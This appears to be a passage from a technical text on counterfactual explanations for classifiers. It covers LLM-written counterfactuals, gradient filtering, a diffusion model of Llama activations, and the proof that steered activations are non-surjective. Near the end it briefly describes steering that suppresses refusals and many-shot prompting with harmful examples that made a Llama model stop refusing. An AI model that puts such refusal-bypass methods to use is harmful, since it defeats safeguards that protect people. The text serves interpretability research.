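A large language model can rewrite the whole text instead of filling a gap. For example, a researcher can ask it to reverse the sentiment of a review with a small change, then run the classifier on the new version. The language model easily makes changes that depend on each other, such as turning "a dull film" into "an exciting film". If the classifier's prediction changes, the new version is a fluent counterfactual.

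However, the edit depends on how the language model, rather than the classifier, interprets the text. The language model would probably never change "sausage" in a restaurant review, because the word doesn't express an opinion. The counterfactual would then make the classifier appear to respond to sensible words and hide the shortcut that XPROA found. A face decoder carries the same risk when it draws a complete smile but the classifier uses only a few pixels.

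The edits may also be larger than necessary. For example, the model might change "a dull film with a poor ending" to "an exciting film with a superb ending". To check whether both changes are needed, one can undo each separately and rerun the classifier. If changing only "poor" to "superb" reverses the prediction, the counterfactual doesn't need the change from "dull" to "exciting".

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can explain their own predictions with counterfactual edits. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually changed the prediction, but with far larger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction. Fluent writing therefore doesn't imply that a model can identify what would change its own decision, let alone another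 classifier's.

### Filtering gradients without generating text

Melamed and Caruana avoid generating text altogether. In their theory, off-manifold gradients are not only nearly unrelated between networks with different starting weights but also tend to be large. They therefore look for words whose gradients are small and similar across several networks:

1. Train a few extra classifiers on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
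2. Compute the gradient with respect to each word's embedding, for the original classifier and for each extra one.
3. Discard words whose gradient in the original classifier is longer than a threshold.
4. For each remaining word, compute the cosine of the angle between the original gradient and each of the others, ignore the signs, and take the average.
5. Return the ten words with the highest averages.

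If the cosines for "poor" are 0.6 and 0.5, their average is 0.55. For "getting", cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 give an average of 0.1 because the sign is ignored. This is about the value expected for two random vectors of 64 numbers. Ignoring the sign also means that a cosine of −0.6 counts as strong agreement, even though the two networks then respond to the same change in largely opposite ways.

For the film reviews, Melamed and Caruana found that 6,000 of the 32,000 input dimensions account for almost all the variance. Off-manifold gradients can therefore point in many directions, although some of these directions exist only because short reviews contain padding. Melamed and Caruana set the threshold for gradient length by looking for a gap in a histogram.

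The main example is a negative review of an action film. The ten words with the longest gradients were mostly neutral, and LIME and SHAP also highlighted neutral words, such as "gets". The new method selected words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a second example, a network had identified a malicious script written in PowerShell, a language for administering computers. The longest gradients belonged to routine network settings, whereas the new method selected the commands that download hidden code, decode it and run it.

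Melamed and Caruana call these results outstanding, but they report only one review and one script, with no score for either dataset. The selected words make sense to a person, as "terribly" did in the nearest-neighbour experiment, but this doesn't show that the classifier relied on them. One could test this by replacing the selected words and checking whether the classifier's score changes more than when the words selected by LIME are replaced.

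The filter may also remove accurate parts of an explanation. A decisive word can have a large gradient for good reason. If the classifier in use has learned an unusual pattern that the retrained ones have not, the method will treat the evidence for that pattern as noise. The method identifies what networks tend to learn from the data, so in the terms of the Shapley debate it is closer to "true to the data" than to "true to the model". The gradients are also comparable only if all the networks use the same word embeddings, because separately trained embeddings could use the 64 numbers in different ways.

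The method is simple and needs no model of the language. It never feeds the classifier an unnatural sentence, and it works for any text on which one can retrain the classifier. It produces attributions but no counterfactuals, because it can't suggest what to write instead.

### A diffusion model of a language model's activations

The vectors inside a language model, usually called activations, are continuous, so methods for images can work on them. In steering, for example, one adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To make the output more positive, a common choice is the average activation for positive texts minus the average for negative ones. If the added vector is too long, the activations leave the region that ordinary text produces and the output becomes garbled.

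Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to recognise and restore realistic activations. They ran web pages through versions of the language model Llama with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and collected a billion activations from a middle layer of each. Training mixes an activation z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

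and the diffusion model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise.

The method corrects a steered activation by mixing it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5) and then removing the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the steered meaning but look like an activation from real text.

Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare generated activations with real ones. They also scored reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few active features.

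| Language model | Two sets of real activations | Diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

For the smaller language model, the diffusion model came close to the best possible score. It had 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model itself. For the larger language model, the diffusion model scored only slightly better than the sparse autoencoder, though the autoencoder had the easier task of reproducing real activations instead of generating new ones.

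With the correction, steered outputs expressed the intended sentiment or character trait more strongly at the same level of fluency, as graded by a language model. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made Llama repeat "the determination of the method" over and over, while the corrected version produced a readable but odd sentence. Strong steering still damaged the outputs. In the examples of an "evil" persona, both the corrected and uncorrected versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

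Single numbers inside the diffusion model were also good indicators of concepts, such as whether a text is about baseball. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks on the larger Llama, the best single number scored 0.87 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single neuron in Llama itself scored 0.82 and the best sparse feature 0.76. These numbers could help describe what an activation represents, but the experiments don't test whether Llama uses those concepts in its decisions.

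The diffusion model has an important limitation: it treats every token separately. A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 activations in each layer, and correcting each one alone may make it realistic without making the combination realistic.

### Why a plausible activation is not yet a sentence

One could create a counterfactual by moving the activations until the prediction changes and then correcting them with the diffusion model. But the user needs a text, and there may not be one that produces those activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that cover most practical models, there is almost surely no prompt that produces a given steered activation exactly.

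Part of the reason is that there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, while the activations fill a continuous space. This would be enough if steering vectors were random, but researchers usually calculate them from the model's own activations, so a match might not be a coincidence. The proof therefore treats the distance between a steered activation and the natural activation for another prompt as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it's either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero. Finding one choice of parameters for which the distance isn't zero rules out the first possibility.

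As a toy example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the steered activation for one prompt is 2θ + 1, and the natural activation for another is θ². They are equal only if θ² − 2θ − 1 = 0, which has two solutions. If θ is initialised randomly, it has probability zero of equalling either solution, and the proof extends this to models after ordinary training. Mishra and colleagues also consider a steering vector chosen to produce a match at one token, and the activations still almost surely differ at the next token.

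An exact match is a strict requirement, since moving an activation by a billionth would typically also destroy the match but hardly change the output. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding of numbers in a computer. The experiments are therefore more informative about whether a prompt could come close. Mishra and colleagues tested three small language models with two kinds of steering, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. They tried to recover each prompt from its activations with an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered all the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered ones it failed at the first token every time, and the closest natural activation was far away.

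Accepting the closest token at each position anyway usually returned the original prompt, so the model gave its unsteered answer.

Longer prompts didn't help either. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or more examples, a Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. A text can therefore produce similar behaviour through a different internal state, so a sentence found as an explanation may change the prediction for a different reason than the change in the activations does.

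Luo and colleagues' correction doesn't remove the gap. Its output depends on continuous random noise, so it should again have zero chance of exactly matching one of the finitely many natural activations. The correction may bring the activation closer to one that a real text would produce, but neither paper measures how close, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Until there is a reliable way to turn such activations into text, one has to search for a sentence separately and run the model on it to check that the prediction changes.
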